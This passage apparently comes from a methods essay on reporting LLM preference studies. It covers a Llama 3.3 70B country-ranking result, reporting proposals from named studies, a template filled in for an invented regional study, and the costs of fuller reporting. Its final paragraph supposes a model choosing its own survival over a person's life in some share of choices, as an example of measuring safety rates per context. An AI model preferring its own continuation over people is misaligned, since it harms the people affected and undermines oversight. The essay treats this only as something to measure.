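> Llama 3.3 70B prefers the Global North.

A better report of the same result would be:

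> In forced choices between 15 countries on four subjective questions, such as which has better vibes, Llama 3.3 70B ranked the seven northern countries higher on average than the eight southern ones in all five contexts. The average gap was 2.7 places (out of a possible 7.5) with no context, 2.6 in news articles, 2.2 in Reddit posts and school essays, and 0.7 in vlog scripts. Rewording the prompts changed these gaps by at most 0.3. The prompt did not allow ties, and the analysis left out answers that changed with the order of the options.

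The longer version needs no extra calls. It supports a stronger claim about direction because it shows that the lean holds in every context tested, and it lets a video company see that the lean nearly disappears in scripts. It still needs a confidence interval for each gap, and without a tie option it can't show how often the model would have called two countries equal.

### Proposals and a template

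Hung proposes that anyone who claims a model prefers one outcome to another should name the instrument with the claim. Hung's study also lists the features it held fixed, such as the deployment context, so that readers can see which effects it can't separate. It shows the main result beside the baseline from simulated data, and gives that result with and without the four questionable outcomes. Hung committed to several of these rules before collecting the data, though only in the project's own repository, not in a public registry.

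*LLMs Contain Multitudes* proposes treating published preferences as measurements made in a context. Its data release contains the choices, the fitted utilities and the models' written reasoning. Huang and colleagues round each figure to the precision its interval supports. They also warn that one of their uncertainty bands shrinks to zero only because of how they resampled the data.

Naming the instrument and context is easy, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with a different instrument or context. Variance components show this for the levels that the study sampled. Raw answers are probably the most valuable thing to publish, because other researchers can use them to recalculate everything else under different rules.

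The template below combines these proposals with the checks from earlier sections. Its entries describe the invented study of regions P and Q, and the results are averaged over the two option orders.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model favours a life in P over one in Q for bare questions and news articles, but not for vlog scripts |
| Model | Exact version, provider, dates of calls, temperature, reasoning on or off |
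| Instrument | Forced choice with a one-letter answer; no other instrument tested |
| Contexts | Bare question, news article, vlog script; chosen by the team |
| Templates | Four, written before data collection; full text attached |
| Order and labels | Both orders; labels A and B only |
| Held fixed | No system prompt, English, new conversation for each question |
| Choice rate for P | Bare 60%, news 58%, vlog 46% |
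| Range across templates | Bare 57–63%, news 55–61%, vlog 43–49% |
| 95% interval, templates as observations | Bare 56–64%, news 54–62%, vlog 42–50% |
| Answers that were not choices | 20% refusals; no hedged or unreadable answers |
| Rank intervals, Holm-corrected | Bare question: P 12–15 and Q 16–19 of 50 outcomes |
| Variance between choice rates | Context 88%, template 12% |
| Other reasonable analyses | 32 of 48 agree; all 16 exceptions are vlogs |
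| Data | All prompts, raw answers and code |

The interval for vlogs reaches 50 per cent, so the claim is only that the preference for P doesn't hold there, not that it reverses. A team that ranks models on one value can report its results in the same form, giving a choice rate and a rank interval for each model.

### What fuller reporting costs

The form is quick to fill in, but some of the measurements it reports take many model calls. In the regional study, running all 24 versions takes 294,000 calls with ten repeats per pair, or 29,400 with one answer per pair in each version. The smaller number is about 2.4 times the calls needed to run a single version with ten repeats. Some extra repeats are still necessary to separate noise from interactions.

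Headlines are harder, because a result with three contexts and an exception takes longer to state. A headline can still be short if it claims only what held in every context, or names the main exception. "Llama favours the Global North, but barely in video scripts" is hardly longer than the version without the exception.

Some readers need a single number to make a decision. They can calculate it by weighting the contexts according to their own use, but only if the report gives a rate for each context. Even then, the data may not separate the candidates, in which case Avelar Menendez and colleagues suggest choosing on cost, speed or robustness. By the same logic, when two models' intervals overlap, a company shouldn't treat one as safer just because it ranks one place higher.

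For a safety check, a developer needs the highest rate in any context, which even a well-weighted average can hide. If a model picks its own survival over a person's life in 1 per cent of choices on average, the rate could be 1 per cent in every context, or 20 per cent in one context out of twenty and zero in the rest. The highest of twenty noisy rates is likely to be an overestimate, so the developer should measure that context again with new answers before publishing the figure.
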